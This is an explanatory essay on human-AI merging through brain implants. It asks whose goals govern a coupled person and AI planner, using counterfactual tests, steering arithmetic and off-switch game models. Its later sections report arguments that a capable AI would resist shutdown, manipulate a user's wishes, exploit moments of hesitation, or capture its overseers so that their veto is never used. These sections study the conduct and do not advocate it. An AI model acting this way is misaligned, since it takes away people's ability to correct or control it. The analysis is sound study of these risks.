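# Which component's goals govern a tightly coupled human-AI system

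## Proposals to merge people with AI and the question of who would steer

A tightly coupled human-AI system is a person and an AI joined so closely that they act as one. Nobody has built one in the full sense, but since about 2016 several people who run AI companies have argued for building them. They mostly argue that machines will become far more capable than humans, and that people who are part of the machines will keep a say in what happens next.

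The proposals leave open whose goals a merged system would pursue. Each part may bring its own goals, and one part may be much better than another at achieving its goals. If the more capable part sets the direction simply because it is more capable, merging would not give people the protection that its proponents want.

### What merging has meant

*The Merge*, a LIFE magazine cover story by the journalist Ashlee Vance, explains that "the Merge" is Silicon Valley's term for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Most people who use the phrase picture a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. If connected to an AI system, such a device could send a person's thoughts to the AI and return its answers without a keyboard or a voice.

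Some people use the word "merge" more loosely. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 post also called *The Merge* that it could mean electrodes in the brain or that everyone becomes "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the process had already begun, with phones that tell people what to do and feeds that determine how they feel. On this reading, an assistant that hears and sees what its user does and gives advice all day amounts to a merger without surgery. Philosophers and novelists have a more radical version, in which artificial parts take over the functions of the brain one at a time until the original tissue does little or nothing. The question of who steers differs between these cases, because a person can take out an earpiece, but after gradual replacement there may be no separate human part left whose wishes could be compared with the machine's.

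The best-known statement of the purpose of merging people with AI comes from Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. The blogger Tim Urban interviewed him at length for *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, published on Wait But Why in 2017. Musk argued that people put information out very slowly, for instance with two thumbs on a phone, and that an AI that has to wait for them will in practice go on without them. He also thought that the more separate an AI is from people, the more it is "other" and the more likely it is to turn on them. A much faster channel would make the AI part of its user, related to the cortex roughly as the cortex is to the older limbic system. Without that, Musk expected humans to end up useless or, in what he called a good outcome, as something like house cats.

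Musk also had a political aim, imagining billions of human-AI pairs who would decide about the future together. Axios' *Elon Musk* summarises a 2018 interview in which he spoke of a "democratization of intelligence" that would keep governments and large corporations from holding a monopoly. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI*, a report on the company's 2019 presentation, medical uses came first in the plan but were a stepping stone.

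Altman reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so a merger is "probably our best-case scenario". He has since co-founded Merge Labs. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* reported in January 2026 that the company had raised $252 million in seed funding. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* gives the start-up's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" and promises interfaces with much higher bandwidth. Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* that people will need an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep their collective grasp on the world.

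Musk's argument mostly concerns how much information can pass between person and machine. But a wider channel carries influence both ways, and his argument does not establish whether the person or the machine would have more influence over the other. Urban raised a related doubt with Musk, which was that even with an interface to the whole brain, the computer would still think vastly faster than the person. Musk granted that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct". Critics go further and argue that the human part would become negligible.

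### The dispute of November 2026

Merging with AI appeals partly because it seems to avoid a harder choice between handing decisions to AI and keeping them even where AI decides better. The leaders of the big AI companies argued publicly over that choice in late November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios report, Mills (2026) cites sources who say that some employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, provided the handover is safe. These employees argue that people ought to drive less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Similarly, they argue, refusing to let an AI prevent disasters looks irrational or even unethical once it can do so better than any person.

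Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they decided worse. Among the rivals who took the other side, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

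Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that he wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that the report had blurred the distinction between an AI that governs a society and one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" to position themselves while building much the same products. Axios stood by its story. Castro reports that Amodei cited earlier essays and interviews in which he had argued for democratic oversight; The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic.

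The distinction between governing and completing a task makes sense if tasks have clear boundaries, as when a passenger names an address and the car drives there. It is harder to apply when a person and an AI share a body, because the tasks that make up a life run into one another.

### One body and two sets of goals

Musk hopes that the AI in such a body would not feel like a second party, and in the Wait But Why essay Urban tries to imagine how that would feel. A hungry person says "I'm hungry" and does not blame the limbic system. Likewise, someone whose AI had just solved a problem would say "I got it". If the AI disagreed with a plan, there would be a real debate, but it would feel like the ordinary struggle between wanting to work and wanting to put work off. Urban admits that he could hold on to this idea only for moments at a time, and that the AI mostly still seemed to him like an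 outside system he was communicating with.

When a person and an AI share one body, any disagreement between them has to end in a single action. Suppose a music teacher shares her body with an AI planner through an implant. The implant reads what she perceives and intends, and it writes back predictions, reminders, and occasionally a feeling that some option is promising. She wants to stay in her small town, near her sister, and play late concerts at weekends. The planner's software scores possible futures and favours the actions that lead to high scores. Its manufacturer made a long and healthy life score highest, so the top-scoring futures have her living in a city with a good hospital and asleep by ten. Two years later she lives in the city and sincerely says that she decided to move.

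Several explanations would fit her change of mind. The planner may have brought up hospitals whenever she was tired and easily worried. It may have given her accurate information about her heart that she would have wanted, in which case her own goals determined the choice. Or she may have changed her mind for reasons unrelated to the planner. An observer would have trouble telling these apart, and so might she. She also didn't have to end up in the city, since a planner built differently could have used all its skill to find a cardiologist within driving distance of her sister.

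Four terms help in discussing cases like this. The teacher and the planner are *components*, the parts of a joined system. Together they form a *composite system*, two or more components whose joint behaviour an observer can describe as that of one agent. They are *tightly coupled* because each continuously shapes the other's inputs and neither normally acts alone. (A driver who follows directions from her phone is not tightly coupled to it, because she can drive without it and it receives little from her beyond a location and a destination.) There is also a *capability asymmetry* between them, a large difference in knowledge, speed or planning ability. It need not favour the planner in everything, since the teacher may know far better what an evening with her sister is worth to her.

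Tight coupling and capability asymmetry can occur separately. Two people in a three-legged race are tightly coupled but about equally capable. A surgeon knows far more about medicine than a patient does, but they lead separate lives.

### What implants can read and write

As of late 2026, brain-reading implants mostly detect attempts to move. Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, has had electrode threads in his motor cortex since January 2024 and uses them to move a cursor, according to Vance. More than 30 people have taken part in the company's studies. In late November 2026, US regulators let it begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage test that can support an application to sell a device, though Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the implant remains investigational. China's regulator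 had gone further in March, when it approved an implanted interface from the company Neuracle for clinical use, according to Chu, in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*.

Speech is the most impressive thing implants can read. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, a 2026 essay on brain interfaces, describes one leading system. Electrodes on 192 channels count neuron firings in 50-millisecond intervals. A neural network turns the counts into probabilities for speech sounds, and a language model assembles the sounds into sentences at 62 words a minute, with roughly one word in four wrong. The electrodes sit in areas that prepare and command movement, so the decoder picks up what the person is trying to say and cannot read private thoughts elsewhere in the brain. However, the same essay describes researchers who used a brain scanner to reconstruct the gist of language that people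 heard or imagined, although participants could spoil the result by thinking of something else.

All of these implants sample a very small part of the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of it. Aleph is developing a rival ultrasound method and has an interest in a low figure, but if anything this one looks high. At 0.001%, a thousand electrodes would capture 860,000 of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, or 860 per electrode.

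Write access, the ability to change the state of a nervous system, is even cruder when the aim is to convey information. In October 2026 a Chicago hospital announced that surgeons had put a visual implant into a third blind patient, with 544 electrodes on 34 small stimulators in the part of the brain that handles sight. Laws (2026) reports in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* that its developers compare the result to looking through the holes of a colander. Neuralink's own visual implant had not yet been put into a person as of early December, according to Radar Digital's *Neuralink presents Blindsight implant to restore vision*.

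Writing to the brain works better when the aim is to regulate it. Deep brain stimulation sends current through electrodes far inside the brain, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. In the newer adaptive form, the device measures a rhythm that accompanies the symptoms and adjusts the stimulation in response. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* puts each loop at under ten milliseconds. Similar systems for depression act on circuits involved in mood, and the essay ranks influence over behaviour as the most worrying long-term risk of two-way interfaces. A few devices now both read from and write to the brain. The German company Cortec says one of its implants has given a stroke patient therapeutic stimulation and control of a computer with the same hardware. Its chief executive called this a first in an interview with Alexander for *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*.

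None of these devices is close to the teacher and her planner. An adaptive stimulator is tightly coupled to its patient, but it can only change the settings of a current. The speech decoder does a little more, since its language model helps choose the words, but it doesn't plan the speaker's life. AI systems that can plan reach people through screens and loudspeakers, which people can walk away from. Healthy volunteers are unlikely to get implants connecting them to such systems soon. The engineer Kenneth Shepard told Axios in 2019 that regulators want an implant's benefits to far outweigh its risks. Brain surgery is easier to justify for paralysis or blindness than for a better connection to a chatbot.

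People have been tightly coupled to simple machines and loosely coupled to capable ones, but nobody has yet been able to study a person tightly coupled to a capable AI planner. The evidence is therefore indirect. Some of it comes from people who take advice from AI or keep an AI assistant at hand all day. The rest comes from pairs without AI, such as a child king and his regent, a client and a lawyer, or an ant and the parasite that changes where it walks. These pairs differ in important ways from a human joined to an AI. Natural selection shaped the parasite to exploit its host, whereas a company that sells an AI planner has at least some reason to keep the customer content. A regent could control which letters reached the king, but he could not put a feeling of confidence directly into the king's head, as a tightly coupled AI might.

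## What it means for one part's goals to govern the whole

When we ask whose goals a joined system pursues, we assume that the system pursues something. But a person and an AI planner are two things, and philosophers disagree about when two things count as one agent.

### When two parts make one agent

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed an undemanding test for having beliefs and desires. An observer taking what he called the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. If this reliably predicts a wide range of behaviour, then on Dennett's view the thing really has beliefs and desires. He included chess computers and even, more modestly, thermostats. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he added that such a system qualifies "whatever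 its innards".

By this standard the music teacher and her AI planner are one agent, even though one part is a brain and the other is software, if an observer can predict what they do together by supposing that the pair wants, say, a long and healthy life. Dennett's method would also make the planner's influence easy to miss. His observer starts by assuming that people have ordinary desires such as survival and comfort, and looks for a special explanation only when a desire is bizarre or harmful, so he wouldn't look for one if the teacher moved closer to a good hospital.

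List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* requires an agent to have more structure. An agent in his sense has beliefs about how things are, goals for how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on those goals in the light of those beliefs. He argues that firms, courts and states meet these conditions because social scientists cannot make sense of what they do without treating them as agents. Workers on strike do not form such an agent, even if they achieve something together, because each worker still acts individually. The members of a group agent may disagree deeply about its direction, but it remains one agent as long as its behaviour cannot be explained without treating it as one. A teacher and her planner could therefore form a single agent even if she argued with it every day.

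In their 1998 paper on the extended mind, Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who writes everything down in a notebook and consults it as readily as other people consult their memories. Because he always carries the notebook and trusts it, they argued, its contents are among his beliefs. By the same reasoning, an AI that met these conditions would be part of its user's mind, and any dispute between the two would be internal to her. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, apply the idea to current systems, arguing that users already absorb AI-generated preferences into their picture of themselves. They recommend designing systems so that the human sets the goals and the AI does tasks such as finding patterns and drawing inferences, but they warn that people may instead slide into "cognitive surrender", handing over their judgement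 without reflection.

Otto's notebook has no goals. If it had scored his possible futures and steered him towards museums, we could call it part of his mind and still not know whether he or the notebook was choosing how he spent his afternoons. Similarly, a craving for cigarettes is part of the smoker, but people still sensibly ask whether it controls her life.

### Changing one part's goals

A component's goals *govern* a composite system if they pass a counterfactual test: changing them, with all else fixed, would change what the system pursues.

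*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar test to identify agents, based on the idea that an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it is not an agent, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider. In another example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right nine times out of ten and ice that makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this, the mouse starts heading left. To separate ends from means, the experimenter then makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it stands. If the mouse stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to reach cheese.

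To find out which component's goals govern the whole system, one can change that component's goals and see how the system's behavior changes. Kenton and colleagues instead change the world and see how the agent responds. For example, an engineer could rewrite the planner's software so that time with family scores highest, while the teacher still wants to live near her sister. Or the planner could keep its original score while the teacher is replaced by someone who would love the city. If the teacher ends up living wherever the planner's score is highest, regardless of what she wants, the planner's goals govern where she lives. If she lives where she wants under either score, her goals do. Often a change to either set of goals would shift the result somewhat, in which case both govern in part. The answer can also differ between decisions, so her goals might govern what she plays while the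 planner's govern where.

Keeping everything else fixed is difficult. The rewritten planner has to be as good at arranging family visits as the old one was at finding hospitals. Otherwise, if it fails to keep her in town, the reason will be a lack of skill. Both parts also need time to adapt to the change.

The test separates governing from several things that resemble it, such as supplying information. If the planner correctly tells the teacher that her local clinic is closing, she may move as a result. But an equally honest planner with a different score would have told her the same thing, so the planner's goals did not decide the matter. Its goals would have decided the matter if the score had affected which true facts it mentioned.

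A veto gives its holder partial control. Kenton and colleagues analyse an agent whose decisions a human can override, and find that the agent generally does best by taking the override into account when choosing its policy. A planner that knows the teacher will refuse any home more than an hour from her sister will stop proposing such homes. Her goals then limit the options, and the planner chooses among the remaining homes, which could be many, according to its own goals. Economists draw a related distinction between formal authority, the recognised right to decide, and real authority, effective control over what is decided.

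A person can also feel in charge when her goals don't govern the whole system. The teacher sincerely says that she decided to move. Dennett counts a person's "unextorted word" as the best evidence of what she wants, but a planner with write access to the teacher's brain might have caused some of her conviction.

### Who does the steering

Doing most of the work is also different from governing, and a little arithmetic makes this clear. Some powered wheelchairs and robot arms blend a person's command with a machine's:

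u = (1 − a)·u_human + a·u_machine

Here u is what the device does, and a is the machine's share, between 0 and 1. The share a does not necessarily measure who governs.

Suppose a man in a wheelchair wants to go through a door on his left, which takes a turn of −10 degrees (left is negative). His hand is weak, so the joystick registers only −4, which alone would take him into the door frame. The machine infers which door he wants and commands −10. If the machine's command has weight a = 0.9, the chair turns 0.1 × (−4) + 0.9 × (−10) = −9.4 degrees, and he gets through. The machine supplied 9 of those 9.4 degrees, or about 96% of the turn, but his goals govern where the chair goes. If he had wanted the door on the right, the joystick would have registered +4, the machine would have commanded +10, and the chair would have turned 9.4 degrees to the right.

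A different machine might always head for the right-hand door, perhaps because the charging station is behind it. If the man pushes left as before, the chair turns 0.1 × (−4) + 0.9 × 10 = 8.6 degrees to the right. The machine's share is still 0.9, but the man's goals now hardly affect where the chair goes.

The counterfactual test gives an awkward result in this comparison. Replacing the helpful machine changed one component's goals and also changed the chair's destination, so strictly speaking the helpful machine's goals governed too. But its only goal about the destination was to go wherever the man wanted. If an engineer changed its other preferences, such as those for gentle turns or low battery use, the chair would take a slightly different path to the same door. The man's goals therefore seem to determine the destination as long as the machine defers to him, though anyone who can switch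 off that deference can take the choice away from him.

A small share of the steering can be enough to decide the outcome. Suppose the machine's share, a, is 0.1, and the chair is going down a corridor that splits at a pillar, with the machine still steering right. For most of the way, the man's firm corrections outweigh the machine's commands. At the pillar he hesitates and the joystick registers only −0.5, while the machine commands +10. The result is 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 10 = +0.55, and the chair goes right, into a passage too narrow to turn round in. The machine's command sets the direction whenever the person's opposing command is smaller than a/(1 − a) times the machine's, or one ninth of it in this case. A machine that can predict when its user will waver can therefore decide the route with little of the steering. A planner that brings up hospitals when the teacher is tired would be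 exploiting the same kind of wavering.

The formula also takes u_human as given. In a tightly coupled system, the machine may be able to change u_human, and then the machine's goals could govern even when a = 0.

### When the goals themselves have changed

Two years after her move, the teacher wants to live in the city, and if she stopped wanting to, the pair would leave. By this test, her goals govern. But the planner may have produced that wish, so the test needs a starting date. If a planner with a different score, installed two years earlier, would have led her to want something else today, then the planner's goals have governed through hers. Her agreement with the planner today proves little, because she would agree with it whether it had adapted to her or had changed what she wants.

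Kenton and colleagues examine a real worry about systems that recommend content, which may push users towards extreme views because extreme users' clicks are easier to predict. Other researchers had proposed scoring such a system on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not raise its score. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers commonly build such models from past click data, which already reflects how people changed after seeing recommendations. If people reacted differently to the content, the model would differ, and so would the system's recommendations. By the standard of the mouse and its cheese, the system is influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. One could check the planner similarly, by finding out whether it would have brought up hospitals as often if doing so had no effect on what the teacher wanted.

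An AI can change a person's mind without taking her over, but the line is difficult to draw. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, propose that an AI overrides a person's goals when it puts her in a situation where what she does serves those goals badly. By this definition, a manipulative advertisement overrides her goals but an informative one does not. They admit that the definition has no natural zero point, since an AI that fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding her goals. A more serious problem is that if a person is less than rational, an AI that maximises her original goals does better by taking over her choices. Her goals would then govern in the sense used here, but she would have no say, and people who hope that merging will preserve human control presumably want more than that.

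The whole may also pursue a goal that neither part has. In a common design for learning systems, one part (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another (the actor) picks the action that the critic rates highest. In Kenton and colleagues' model, the critic aims only to predict accurately and the actor aims only to follow the critic's ratings, but together they seek reward. An analyst who treated the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system wasn't trying to influence the reward. The same could happen with the teacher and a different planner. If the software aimed only to have its suggestions accepted, and she wanted only to stop making decisions, together they might steadily pursue whatever was easiest to agree to.

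The counterfactual test for the teacher and the planner should include a third set of goals, those of the company that built the planner. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Most AI systems trained by reward are in the same position once training ends, because what they have learned is frozen. If the company came to care more about subscriptions than about lifespans and sent out an update, the pair might start pursuing something that neither the teacher nor the old planner had aimed at.

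Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes an AI's principal from its owner. The principal is the party on whose behalf the AI acts, and can revoke its authority to do so. The owner keeps the AI running and can shut it down. A customer may hold one of these powers while a vendor holds the other. Both are separate from the power to set the score the AI optimises. For example, a teacher may be able to dismiss her AI planner at any time even though she didn't choose what it optimises.

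### What behaviour can reveal

The counterfactual test requires knowing what the goals were before and after the change. Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone is not enough to identify them. They split a person into a reward function R, which measures how good each action is for her in each situation, and a decision procedure p, which turns R into behaviour with whatever skill and bias she has. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Any R is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a p that produces that behaviour regardless of R.

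Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't reliably identify her goals. When Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person has no preferences and follows a fixed routine. In another, she wants exactly what she does at each moment and is perfectly rational about it. Reversing both the reward function and the procedure for choosing actions gives an explanation about as simple as the original, with the opposite goals. So the move to the city fits a teacher who wanted to live there and planned well, but it also fits one who wanted to stay near her sister and planned extremely badly, and watching her for longer won't necessarily show which explanation is right.

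People routinely judge one another's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans want and what counts as sensible, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Dennett's advice to start by assuming rationality and ordinary desires is an example. Such assumptions are less obviously safe for a person joined to an AI, because nobody has experience of what such pairs normally want.

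Looking inside a system can help identify its goals when its behavior fits more than one explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand and calls a bet from a confident opponent, Bob. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. If Alice were a program, someone reading her code could see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided that the variables meant what their names suggested. With a human brain, most of the problem is finding out what the "variables" mean.

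*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how strongly behaviour points to a given goal by comparing two predictions of what a system will do. One assumes that the system seeks the goal with some best-fitting degree of competence, and the other that it acts at random. The score is how much better the goal-based prediction does, on a logarithmic scale. A mouse choosing between two directions scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69, the maximum, if it always does. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score depends on how systematically the mouse's movement is related to the cheese, whether towards it or away.

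An observer could calculate such scores for the teacher and her planner, one for long life and another for closeness to her sister. A high score for long life would be evidence about what the pair pursues, but not about which component is responsible. A score could also be high for something that is only a means to the pair's goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect its goal only through some intermediate step, it will look at least as goal-directed towards that step as towards the goal. If living near a hospital were the pair's only route to a long life, they would score at least as high for living near a hospital as for long life. The scores also depend on which outcomes the observer thinks to measure, and they can change when the surroundings do. The calculation requires trying out different policies in the system's environment, so a record of the teacher's past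 two years would not be enough.

Some of these problems are a reason to examine a system's internal activity as well as its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate small grid mazes to a goal square. One version of the maze contained a key but no door for it to open. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. From behaviour alone, that could look like a weak desire for keys. Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that read information out of a model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of where the model placed itself and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. If an agent is mistaken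 about where the goal is, a wrong turn is not evidence against its wanting to get there. However, navigating a small grid is much simpler than planning a life, and a map is easier to find in a model's internal activity than a motive.

Tools like these apply mainly to the AI part of a joined system. Engineers can rewrite the planner's score and run it again, but they cannot replace the teacher's love for her sister without changing anything else about her, or send her back two years to try another planner. So researchers have to look for cases where circumstances changed one party's goals, or replaced that party, while the other stayed much the same.

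## Arguments that the more capable part takes over, and the replies

People who doubt that humans would steer a merged system have mostly reasoned from general principles. They argue that the human part would do only a tiny share of the thinking, that the AI would have an incentive to avoid interruption, and that waiting for a person would slow the system down.

### The shrinking human share

One argument compares processing power. In *The Artilect War*, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis estimates that the human brain performs about 10¹⁶ bit operations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with ten thousand connections each, signalling up to ten times a second. He thinks a handheld machine that stores one bit per atom could reach 10⁴⁰. If someone joined the two, the brain would do about one part in 10²⁴ of the processing. De Garis predicts a war over whether to build such machines, in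 which the opponents will argue that a person with that much machinery attached hardly differs from a machine with no person in it.

Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, partly agrees. The physicist Stephen Hawking had proposed connecting brains directly to computers, so that artificial brains would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it. Kurzweil called this desirable and inevitable, but he expected it to let people keep pace with AI for only a couple more decades, until about the middle of the century, after which the biological part would become "pretty trivial".

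The argument's stated premise is that the human part will do a vanishing share of the joint system's thinking. To conclude that the machine will set the direction, it also needs the premise that whichever part does most of the thinking sets the goals. The first premise may well come true, but the helpful wheelchair showed that the second is false as a general rule. With a machine share of 1 − 10⁻²⁴, the man's push would have almost no weight in the formula, yet the chair would still go to his door as long as the machine's command depended on what he wanted. Picking one destination out of a thousand takes only ten bits, however much computation it takes to get there.

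A *control point* is a place in a system where a small input changes what the whole system pursues. Older, smaller circuits in the brain may steer the human cortex in this way. De Garis's arithmetic suggests that a person in a merged system would need to hold a control point to matter at all, but it gives no reason to think she would lose it.

How the parts are joined also affects whether a person keeps her values. An extension that worked like the brain and grew into it gradually might leave her values roughly as they were. Software that worked very differently could change how the rest of her brain operates, and so change what she wants. That risk would grow as more of her thinking passed through the software.

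Kurzweil took comfort in machine intelligence deriving from human intelligence, and he believed people could shape it to reflect human values if they agreed on what those were. But the origin of a system's goals does not settle who governs it now. A planner's designers may have given it humane values years ago, while nothing the music teacher wants today affects what it does.

### A reason to stop interference

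The arithmetic leaves out any motive for the machine to take the control point away. The blogger niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, supplies one for the case of a person merged with an AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. The AI is a maximiser, which means that it pursues some goal as far as it can.
2. The person has different goals.
3. The person can interfere with the AI's actions, goals or policies.
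4. Interference would leave the AI's goal less fully achieved.
5. Therefore the AI has reason to remove the person's ability to interfere.

On this view, merging helps to make AI safe only if the AI already shares human goals or is not a maximiser.

Tight coupling would make the removal easier. According to niplav, people have long experience of others trying to manipulate them through speech, but the brain has no comparable defences against an attack on its neurons. A read-only implant would avoid this danger, but an AI might still manipulate a user who was inspecting its inner workings, by making her tools show her something misleading.

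The AI's goal need not be hostile. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an AI that correctly aims at human welfare. Such an AI has no reason to destroy people, but it may have reason to make sure that they never overrule it. It could do this without harming anyone, by becoming indispensable or by influencing what they decide. People would then have a veto they could never effectively use. For example, a planner that aimed to give the teacher a long life would score higher if she stopped thinking of overruling it.

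Clark also models what might deter an AI from capturing the people who oversee it. If a few people hold the veto on behalf of a large population, harm to those few barely changes total welfare, so it does little to deter the AI. A planner that served only the teacher would count any harm to her in full. This is a point in favour of Musk's billions of human-AI pairs over one AI with a handful of overseers. However, the deterrent works only if capture makes her worse off by the planner's own measure, and a score based on how long and healthily she lives doesn't fall when she loses her say in decisions.

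The argument leaves open how strong the AI's reason would be. Clark concedes that it establishes an incentive and does not predict what an AI will do. Gallow, a critic Clark discusses, finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires would have some bias towards preserving those desires and keeping its options open, but no better than even odds of promoting its own survival. Clark also cites a theorem by Turner and colleagues that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. A particular AI could still have a reward function that does not.

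The first premise is also open to challenge. niplav assumes for convenience that the AI is a maximiser, because the available mathematical descriptions of the alternatives are unsatisfactory. One proposal for making AI systems accept shutdown is to give them incomplete preferences, so that they do not rank certain outcomes against each other. Clark accepts that the argument does not apply to such systems.

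### Whether current models have aims of their own

A more basic reply is that becoming more capable does not give a system goals. A program that finds the fastest route to any address has no preference among addresses, and making it ten times better at finding routes would not create one. If the AI part of a merged system were like this, the system could pursue only the human's goals.

But a user can supply a goal and then change her mind. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats co-author Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee still has a reason to avoid being switched off before it does. Suppose the teacher told her planner two years ago to put her health first. If the planner treats that instruction as settled, her change of mind today is interference, even though the goal was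 originally hers. A route finder avoids this problem because it has no goal between requests, but a planner that shapes her life all day would need a goal that persists between them.

The evidence on current models is mixed. Clark concludes in a review that reward tampering, in which a system manipulates its own reward signal, and goal misgeneralisation, in which it learns a different goal from the intended one, are measurable in current systems. The maze-running language model also did something nobody had asked for when it sometimes picked up a useless key, but that looks more like a habit than the pursuit of a goal of its own.

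The interference argument requires the model to have a settled aim that human intervention would threaten. Clark writes that it is still an open question whether the most advanced trained models internally represent shutdown as undesirable. Researchers also disagree about how common agents with settled goals are. The formal results don't resolve this disagreement. For example, Krakovna and Kramar, whom Clark cites, assume that an agent has learned a goal compatible with its training, and argue that it will then probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

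Even a weak aim could matter in a tightly coupled system. Over several years, the user would hesitate many times, as at the pillar, and a slight bias in the planner would be enough to decide the outcome.

### An AI that is unsure what people want

An AI that aims to satisfy a person's wishes, but doesn't know exactly what they are, may have a reason to let her interfere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a simple game between a human and a robot. The robot can act immediately, propose the action and wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or press the off switch. Its goal is to do what is best for her, and her decision gives it information about what that is.

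Suppose the planner is considering whether to arrange the teacher's move to the city. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the move is worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. Staying is worth 0. If the planner acts without asking, it can expect

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If it asks, and the teacher judges faultlessly, she will approve a good move and stop a bad one. It can then expect

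0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

So asking is better by 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

People also make mistakes. If the teacher gives the wrong answer with probability q, whether the move is good or bad, the planner can expect

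6 × (1 − q) − 4q = 6 − 10q

from asking. This falls to 2 when q = 0.4, and beyond that point the planner does better by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible, they say, to show the toddler a big red off switch.

Whether the planner gains by asking depends as much on its own confidence as on the teacher's reliability. With these stakes, if it thinks the move is good with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, asking helps only when q is less than 1 − p, meaning that she is wrong less often than the planner expects to be. If the planner is 99% confident, she must be wrong less than once in a hundred times. If it is certain, asking brings no gain even when she is never wrong, and any chance of error makes asking worse than not asking. An AI that became very good at working out what she wanted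 would therefore have less and less reason to consult her. If its confidence was justified, she would get what she wanted but would no longer have a say.

In the original paper's main model of error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and extends the analysis to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error. Designers can't solve the problem just by making an AI extremely unsure, because it then couldn't choose useful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this trade-off gets worse as the number of possible actions grows, and an AI planning a person's whole life would have a great many.

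The game assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants, a simplification that matters especially for a merged system. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself. An implant that read the teacher's reactions directly from her brain would be such a source.

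The game also assumes that the action's value to the human is fixed. Under that assumption, the planner would gain nothing by pressuring the teacher into approving everything, because it could no longer learn from her approval whether the move was good for her. Its expected result would drop from 6 back to 2. But if it could change her wishes so that the move was certain to be worth +10 to her, and its goal counted those new wishes, it could expect 10, more than the 6 it gets by asking. An AI that is uncertain what a person wants therefore has a reason to consult her, but not necessarily a reason to avoid changing what she wants.

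### The human as bottleneck

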